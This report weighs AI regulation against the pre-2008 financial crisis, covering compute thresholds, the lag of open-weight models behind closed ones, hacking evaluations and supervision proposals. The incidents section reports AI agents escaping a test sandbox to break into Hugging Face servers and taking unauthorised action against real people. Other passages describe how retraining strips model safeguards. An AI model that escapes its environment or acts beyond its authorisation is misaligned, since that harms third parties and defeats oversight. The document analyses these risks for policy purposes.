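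The research organisation Epoch AI publishes each model's estimated training compute and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. In each row below, the later model scored higher than the earlier one with much less training compute.

| Earlier model | Compute | Score | Later model | Compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
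| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142.0 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142.2 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

The later models are all open-weight, come from Chinese companies, and fall below both thresholds. The comparison with GPT-4 implies that the compute needed for its score fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year. The gap between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 is far too large to be explained by six months of progress alone. Epoch AI calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, and some developers train more efficiently than others. A later model may also have learned from the outputs of a larger one, in which case its own compute understates the total needed to produce that ability.

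By the same estimates, even training GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, took only 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, below the state threshold of 10^26. That figure is also speculative, and the state laws would still cover OpenAI if it had trained any other model above that threshold.

There is little sign that developers shrink their models to escape a threshold. If they did, many models should fall just below 10^25. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 9.7 × 10^24, but such estimates are too rough to show whether it is above or below the threshold. Most of the other leading open models since mid-2025 took between 3 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24. Developers didn't need to stay that far below the threshold to avoid it, so cost and a shortage of chips are more likely explanations.

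A fixed threshold keeps covering the developers that train with the most compute, but models below it gradually gain the abilities that worried lawmakers when they set it. This matters most for abilities that remain dangerous even after the best models have advanced well beyond them, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. The European Commission can extend the main duties to a smaller model, but only if it notices the model first.

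### How far open-weight models trail

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the highest-scoring open model available and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This method favors open models, because one counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of repeated estimates from resampled test results. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the lag to six months. Kimi K2.6, for instance, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 but below Gemini 3 Pro from that November.

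Both estimates may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Epoch AI also cannot score models that companies have not released. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared the hacking skills of open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as a closed model from February. On simulated attacks against company networks, it matched a closed model from the previous November. The open model's lag was therefore four to seven months, down from the six to ten months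 that AISI measured through most of 2025.

The simulated networks contained deliberate weaknesses and had no defenders. There were also few networks, so AISI treats that result as weaker evidence. It warns that the narrower gap does not predict whether open models will match two closed models from April 2026 that made unusually large advances in hacking.

That same month, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On one simulated network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.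 Moonshot has since published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Later estimates do not show the gap between open and closed models steadily closing. In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) measured the gap using a version of Epoch AI's index made for hacking skills. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days that open models took to match closed models' earlier scores.

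| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

A model that trails by six months can still be dangerous, at least for hacking. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, produced working attacks on widely used software in a controlled test. The test provides no evidence about biological weapons, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results.

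### Why nobody can recall a published model

The developer of a closed model runs it on computers it controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, block customers, add filters or withdraw the model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to take its Fable 5 model offline three days after its public release, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS. Such an order would not work on a model whose weights are already on thousands of private computers. After Italy banned the DeepSeek app in early 2025, people could still download the company's models.

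Safeguards inside the model are also easy to remove, because anyone can retrain the weights that make it refuse harmful requests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 AISI finding that a few dozen training examples can undo such safeguards in minutes. Even without retraining, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking in the government tests.

Gomes points out that some closed models have the same weakness, because their developers let customers retrain them. Researchers removed safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. But OpenAI, unlike the publisher of an open model, could inspect what its customers were doing or switch the service off.

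A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it is hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but Özcan and colleagues note allegations that they were used for Chinese military purposes. CEPS proposes putting duties on the sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face. That could reduce casual downloads and give regulators a company they can regulate, but CEPS acknowledges that the files spread through many other channels.

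### Did restrictions push people towards open models?

Gomes argues that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative drives people to tools that nobody monitors. The paper offers three main pieces of evidence, which differ in what they can prove.

The strongest evidence that AI risk moves outside the rules comes from chip smuggling. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. Without US export restrictions, the smugglers would have had no reason to falsify papers, so the rule changed their behaviour. But the rule covered hardware sales abroad, so the case does not show how developers respond to safety duties.

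Gomes also cites the growth of Hugging Face, which hosted more than two million public models by 2025. Many of these are small adaptations of other models, and people could use the leading closed models throughout that period. The number of models would probably have risen even without restrictions.

The third piece of evidence is a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey is evidence that employees ignore their employers' bans, but not that bans increase the use of such tools, because it did not compare these organisations with similar ones that had no ban. The tools also may not have been open models, since a public chatbot run by a covered developer would count too.

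Timing also weighs against the idea that AI safety laws created the supply of open models, because open models were already close behind the leading models before developers had these duties to avoid. Epoch AI's estimate of a three-month lag covers January 2023 to October 2025. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, and the first of the state laws took effect in January 2026.

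Price is another reason to choose an open model. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In November 2026 the testing company Vals found that a DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of its hacking objectives for $2 to $3 an attempt. A restricted OpenAI model completed 81 percent for $17 to $46, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. Many customers would accept that difference in quality to save so much money, regardless of the law.

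There is better evidence that export controls encourage foreign companies to develop their own technology. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes a study of a 2007 US rule on exports to China. Imports of the restricted goods fell at first, but the affected Chinese firms then spent more on research and filed more patents in those technologies. Stout also quotes Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate AI developers as firms, calling China's open-weight strategy partly "an unintended byproduct of US export controls". The study supports the general mechanism, but Ball's claim that it applies to AI is only his judgement.

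A recent White House framework for voluntary reviews of the hacking risks of certain closed models reportedly did not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Developers could therefore avoid a review by publishing a model's weights, but they would gain little from publishing a valuable model for this reason, because they can already refuse the review.

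A convincing test would compare similar countries or companies before and after a new restriction that applied to only some of them. If use of open models grew faster where the restriction applied, the restriction would be a plausible cause. Gomes cites no such comparison.

### Relocation and foreign models

No leading developer is known to have moved to another country to escape an AI safety law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a 2023 news report that OpenAI might leave the EU if the rules there were too strict, but OpenAI stayed. Abiri claims that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. Much of the research he cites on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules, so it's weak evidence about AI companies.

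Moving offices would achieve little, because EU and state laws also apply to foreign developers. To avoid those laws, a company would also have to give up its customers there.

Some companies have withheld products instead. In September 2024 Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models that could process images gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. Meta's dispute with European regulators at the time was about training on personal data, and the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were still almost a year away, so the restriction may not have been a response to the Act. Withholding a release also moves risk oddly, because law-abiding European firms lose access to the model while anyone willing to ignore the licence can find a copy.

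In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to sign only the chapter on safety and security. These refusals show that companies object to parts of the code, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

The supply of Chinese models is much better documented than the reasons people use them. Most of the strongest open models in Epoch AI's table come from Chinese companies. China regulates these companies, but Özcan and colleagues describe its 2023 measures on generative AI as focused on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less attention to testing for unexpected behaviour.

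Enforcing European law against a Chinese developer is hard. CEPS counts investigations in 13 jurisdictions after DeepSeek's success in January 2025, yet the model's weights stayed available. It is still unclear how many European users chose a Chinese model because of regulation rather than because it was cheap or could run on their own computers.

Both chips and abilities may have crossed borders in the case of Kimi K3. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building the model by copying from Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale. According to Stout, he also said that Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand. If he is right, export controls led the company to use computers in a third country, and a model from a regulated American developer supplied some of Kimi K3's ability. Anthropic had separately accused three Chinese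 developers, including Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. But the accusers are a rival and a government considering sanctions, and neither established how much of Kimi K3's performance came from copying.

### Incidents at the leading developers

The serious incidents with AI agents that came to light in 2026 happened mainly at leading developers. An agent is a model that can use software and carry out a long task by itself. Stout describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which its models escaped from the isolated environment of an internal hacking test and broke into servers at Hugging Face. Several others happened in tests that leading developers ran with outside contractors. AISI also reported that agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

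OpenAI is the kind of large developer California wrote its law for, and the law had been in force for six months when the company disclosed the break-in. The incident did not depend on cheap training, published weights or a foreign supplier. Hugging Face did use an open model, GLM-5.2, but to help defend itself, according to The Next Web.

These cases are strong evidence that serious risks remain inside the rules, but they cannot show how much risk lies outside. Leading developers and government testers record what their agents do and have reasons to disclose a serious incident. Someone running an altered open model on private computers may keep no records and has little reason to report anything. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there had been no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety.

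The most capable models also still belong to the leading developers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index in November 2026. A month later, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model had failed every time.

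AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for this test. The network had no human defenders, and a mistake in its setup gave the models a better starting position than intended. Even so, the models solved problems more independently than on any earlier AISI network. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if open models stay six to seven months behind on hacking, anyone could download an open model with similar skills by March or April 2027.

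## How far the comparison between 2008 and AI holds

Writers compare AI with the financial crisis to argue for different things. Philipp Paech, a law professor at the London School of Economics, wants governments to pay for much more supervision. In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* (July 2026), he argues that AI regulators face the same problems as financial supervisors did before 2008, because the firms operate across borders, change faster than the law and know far more than the officials who oversee them. The article draws on *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a study Paech and Cohen wrote for the OECD.

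US supervisors themselves set the capital charge on conduits, and examiners at Washington Mutual recorded hundreds of problems without making the bank fix them. Paech's claim that before 2008 a shadow banking sector of some $60 trillion worked "almost entirely outside the regulators' line of sight" is therefore too simple. The lesson Mehta starts from, that finding a risk does not mean anyone will act on it, fits this record better. He proposes that AI developers and testers report dangerous abilities to a government office, which would pass the reports to expert groups with response plans agreed in advance.

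Ball and Ramakrishnan borrow the idea of supervising firms rather than products. They argue that if hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on one AI system, attackers who find a flaw in it could disrupt much of the economy, even if the model could not cause a catastrophe by itself.

Others want to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the SEC's supervision. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Mark Thomas (2026) proposes a similar body for AI, with compulsory membership. Google backed the idea in June 2026, and by July the Trump administration was considering a version of it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

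*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) accepts a self-regulatory body only as one part of AI regulation. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that FINRA rests on nearly a century of securities law and that a government agency approves its work, while AI has no comparable system. The paper also describes a draft bill that Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers, which would let developers pay the evaluators who check their models. Before 2008, bond sellers likewise paid the agencies that rated their bonds. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

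### Five links between the rules and the damage

A rule pushes risk outside the perimeter only if it is burdensome enough that firms want to avoid it and a close substitute exists outside. The other three links in the table determine how much damage follows.

| Link | Finance before 2008 | AI in late 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule worth avoiding | Capital charges could turn a profit into a loss | Developers mainly have to test, publish and report | Weak |
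| A close substitute outside | Conduits held the same kinds of loans as banks | Open-weight models are cheaper but months behind | Good for ordinary tasks |
| A way for harm to come back inside | Guarantees, loans and forced sales | Hacking, and reliance on the same few models | Partial |
| A supervisor who sees only part | OTS and the states each saw part of AIG | Regulators see little of internal use or altered copies | Strong |
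| A state able to step in | The Federal Reserve could lend to AIG | Governments can stop a closed model but not recall a published one | Closed models only |

Capital rules gave banks a stronger reason to avoid them than any AI law gives developers. The largest state fine for a first violation is trivial for a big developer. EU fines can reach 3 percent of annual revenue, but a developer can escape them by complying, which costs little compared with training a leading model.

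Stricter rules could make this link much stronger. Under Thomas's plan, every model would have to pass safety tests before its developer could use it, even internally. If the tests delayed each release by three months, a company could lose much of its lead over open-weight rivals. Goodhart's argument is therefore more useful for forecasting the possible effects of strict AI rules than for describing the effects of the present ones.

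How well an open model substitutes for a newer one depends on the user. Someone who wants emails summarised may not notice that the open model is six months behind, but a company with a hard programming problem will. An attacker may even prefer the older model if the newer one refuses to help.

The two cases also differ in who bears the losses. A bank that guaranteed a conduit lost money when the conduit's assets fell in value, so it had a reason to check them. If someone uses an open model to attack a hospital, the hospital bears the loss and the leading closed developers owe nothing. Those developers therefore have less reason than the banks had to worry about what happens outside the regulatory perimeter.

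A closer parallel with finance is that many firms rely on the same few suppliers. Paech reports that the OECD and the Financial Stability Board already see this as a possible source of financial crises. If twenty funds use one model to decide when to sell, an error in how it interprets the news may lead them all to sell on the same day. Mehta adds that developers share cloud providers, training data and software tools, so one way of getting around safeguards may work against several companies. These dangers resemble the common shock that the dissenting crisis commissioners described, and they can start with developers that regulation fully covers.

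The fourth link is the strongest, because no regulator can yet add up the risks across the industry. Mehta concedes that bank supervisors needed decades of reporting before they could measure how the largest banks were connected, and that no equivalent measurements exist for AI.

Anthropic's Fable 5 shows that a government can stop a closed model quickly. The Commerce Department did it with export controls, a tool designed for another purpose, and lifted them within weeks after informal negotiations. Paech warns that improvising in a crisis is expensive, and he contrasts the chaos around Lehman Brothers with the smoother handling of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023. But officials improvised part of that response too, deciding over a single weekend to protect deposits above the insurance limit.

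### Where the comparison breaks down

Spanish and Portuguese banks seem to have stayed out of conduits because they had to hold the same capital against assets in conduits as against assets on their balance sheets. AI has no equally simple fix, because companies would publish model weights and training would get cheaper even if there were no AI safety laws. Applying the same duties to every developer might improve the testing of new models, but it would not restore control over models already published.

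The risks outside the regulatory perimeter also differ in kind. A conduit held loans that a bank might have made itself, whereas the most capable AI systems belong to developers that the rules already cover. An official with time for only one inspection should therefore probably visit a leading developer. That choice was much harder in finance, because AIG's derivatives unit could endanger the system as much as a large bank could.

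AIG's immediate problem was a shortage of cash, which the Federal Reserve could lend it within a day. Mehta points out that no central bank can do anything similar once a dangerous AI system has spread. The nearest substitute is to protect the targets. If an open model can find a flaw in widely used software, the software's owner can fix it, although attackers may exploit it first. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, defenders have slower options, such as developing a vaccine.

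People can measure most financial losses afterwards, and a government can sometimes recover what it spent, but nobody could reverse mass deaths caused by AI. The contrast is not absolute, since people also lost homes and years of work in the financial crisis, and a company can claim compensation for many AI failures. Still, supervisors can learn from repeated small failures only if society can survive the worst possible one. The possibility of a failure it could not survive is a reason to act on weaker evidence than a bank supervisor would need, though it is not enough to decide which rule to adopt.

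Mehta lists other differences, including that auditors cannot check an AI system's abilities on a balance sheet and that no market continuously reprices a developer's risk. The missing market price may matter less than he suggests, because AIG's trading partners began demanding cash only after the damage had started. The difference in speed matters more, because he expects AI abilities to change over weeks or quarters, while credit booms last for years.

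### Designating developers

Under Mehta's proposal, supervisors would designate a developer if its failure or compromise could have serious effects across the AI industry, because of its models' abilities, the computing power it controls or the number of businesses that depend on it. The required safeguards would increase with the developer's overall importance. Thomas would start with a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and let officials designate other companies that had clearly structured themselves to avoid it. He would have the government, not the developers, set the threshold, because the threshold determines who pays for the system and who votes on its rules.

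The main objection is that designation requires a defensible estimate of harm. MetLife had audited accounts and known creditors, yet a court rejected its designation partly because the council had not estimated the losses properly. An AI supervisor would have far less information for such an estimate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation, namely that it depends on measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors that policymakers have yet to create.

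A fixed rule avoids much of this problem. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending test, officials would have to prove only how much a company spent. But, as they concede, the test could miss a dangerous model from a developer that spends little.

Designation also depends on who is in power. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026) says the Financial Stability Oversight Council's latest proposal would make designation "all but impossible". Mehta also worries that a government could use designation to punish developers it dislikes. He would let companies challenge designations in court, and would require the legislature to renew the system periodically.

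### Scoring a model's risk

Mehta applies his risk score, training compute multiplied by autonomy and reach, to a hypothetical model that about 400 researchers use inside the company that built it. The model has many software tools and persistent memory but cannot release code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. It writes code for a system that feeds the company's products, so its reach is 0.15, higher than that of a fully isolated model.

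The company has disclosed only part of what the model can access. Mehta therefore gives each factor a range and uses the top of it:

| | Best estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Score | 3.15 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^25 |

In his example, the strictest tier begins at 5 × 10^25, so the company's secrecy puts the model in that tier. This gives developers a reason to disclose more.

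Models in that tier need 1,000 hours of safety testing. Testers have spent 1,680 hours on this one, but Mehta counts an hour for less if the tester works for the developer or has limited access. The company's own 1,200 hours count as 360, a contractor's 400 as 196, and a government institute's 80 as 32, for a total of 588. The company could make up the shortfall with about 840 more hours from the contractor or 1,370 from its own staff. The model also behaves less reliably under pressure than the tier requires. The company would have to restrict the model's network access, stop it from writing to the product system until an independent audit, and add no users or tools in the meantime.

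All these thresholds are illustrative, but better numbers would not fix the formula's serious weakness in detecting risk that builds up across the industry. Mehta measures autonomy and reach against the highest levels seen in the industry so far, so if every leading model became twice as autonomous, their scores would not rise. A model that stayed the same would score lower whenever a rival set a new high for autonomy. Mehta would also track tests for dangerous abilities and trends in benchmark scores, which might catch what the formula misses.

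Mehta is most concerned that developers would lower their scores without lowering the risk, as banks did by choosing favourable assumptions in their own capital models. International bank rules now set a floor based on a standard method. If that method gives a bank $100 million of risk-weighted assets and the bank's own models give $50 million, the bank has to count at least $72.5 million. Mehta wants standard tables for autonomy and reach to set a similar floor for developers' scores, with outside audits. The floor works only if the standard method is sound, and nobody has yet tested such a method for AI.

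### Supervising through cloud providers

Bank supervisors can learn about a private credit fund by examining the bank that lends to it. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose a similar approach for AI, because many developers rent computers from a few large cloud companies. The cloud companies would check who their customers are, record how much computation each customer uses and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. Banks already do similar checks to prevent money laundering.

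A cloud company can probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 60 days, and each performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. The total is:

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

That figure is above the EU's threshold but below the states'. The provider could report it without reading the customer's code, but could not confirm what data the customer used or whether anyone had run a safety test.

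The information is less independent when the developer owns the data centre or works closely with its owner, as many leading developers do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own computing. This would close the legal gap, but those companies would be reporting on their own conduct. Incentives also differ from those in banking, because a bank loses money if the fund it lends to fails, while a cloud company gets paid whether or not its customer's model is safe.

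The proposal is weakest on published models. Retraining one with 3 × 10^21 FLOP would take eight of the chips in the example about 11 days, and anyone could do it on private computers. Thomas would bar American cloud companies from hosting foreign models that have not passed the required tests, and would keep a register of approved open-weight models. He concedes that this would work better for businesses than for individuals, and that determined users would still get access. Those users may include the most dangerous attackers.

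President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, began to bring in identity checks for foreign customers. Large training projects could move to countries without such checks.

### Common standards between countries

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international bank standards. It has no power to enforce them, so each country writes them into its own rules. Mehta suggests the same arrangement for AI. He thinks agreement between the United States, the EU and a third major power would remove much of the benefit of moving elsewhere, especially if they also used export controls against countries that stayed out.

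The best reason to doubt this comes from Paech, who argues that financial supervisors could at least agree after 2008 that they wanted stability, while governments disagree about what digital rules are for. They differ, for example, on how to weigh privacy and free expression against innovation. He recommends cooperating where interests align and making foreign companies meet local rules in exchange for market access. A narrow standard on biological weapons might therefore succeed where a general AI code would not. But market access gives a government little influence over a company that publishes its model for free and has no local business.

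A shared standard can also spread a mistake, as the international capital rules did before 2008 by favouring highly rated debt. Thomas reports that Google favours a system in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts other countries' approvals. European authorities relied on a similar arrangement when they accepted OTS's supervision of AIG as equivalent to their own, and OTS did little to restrain the company.
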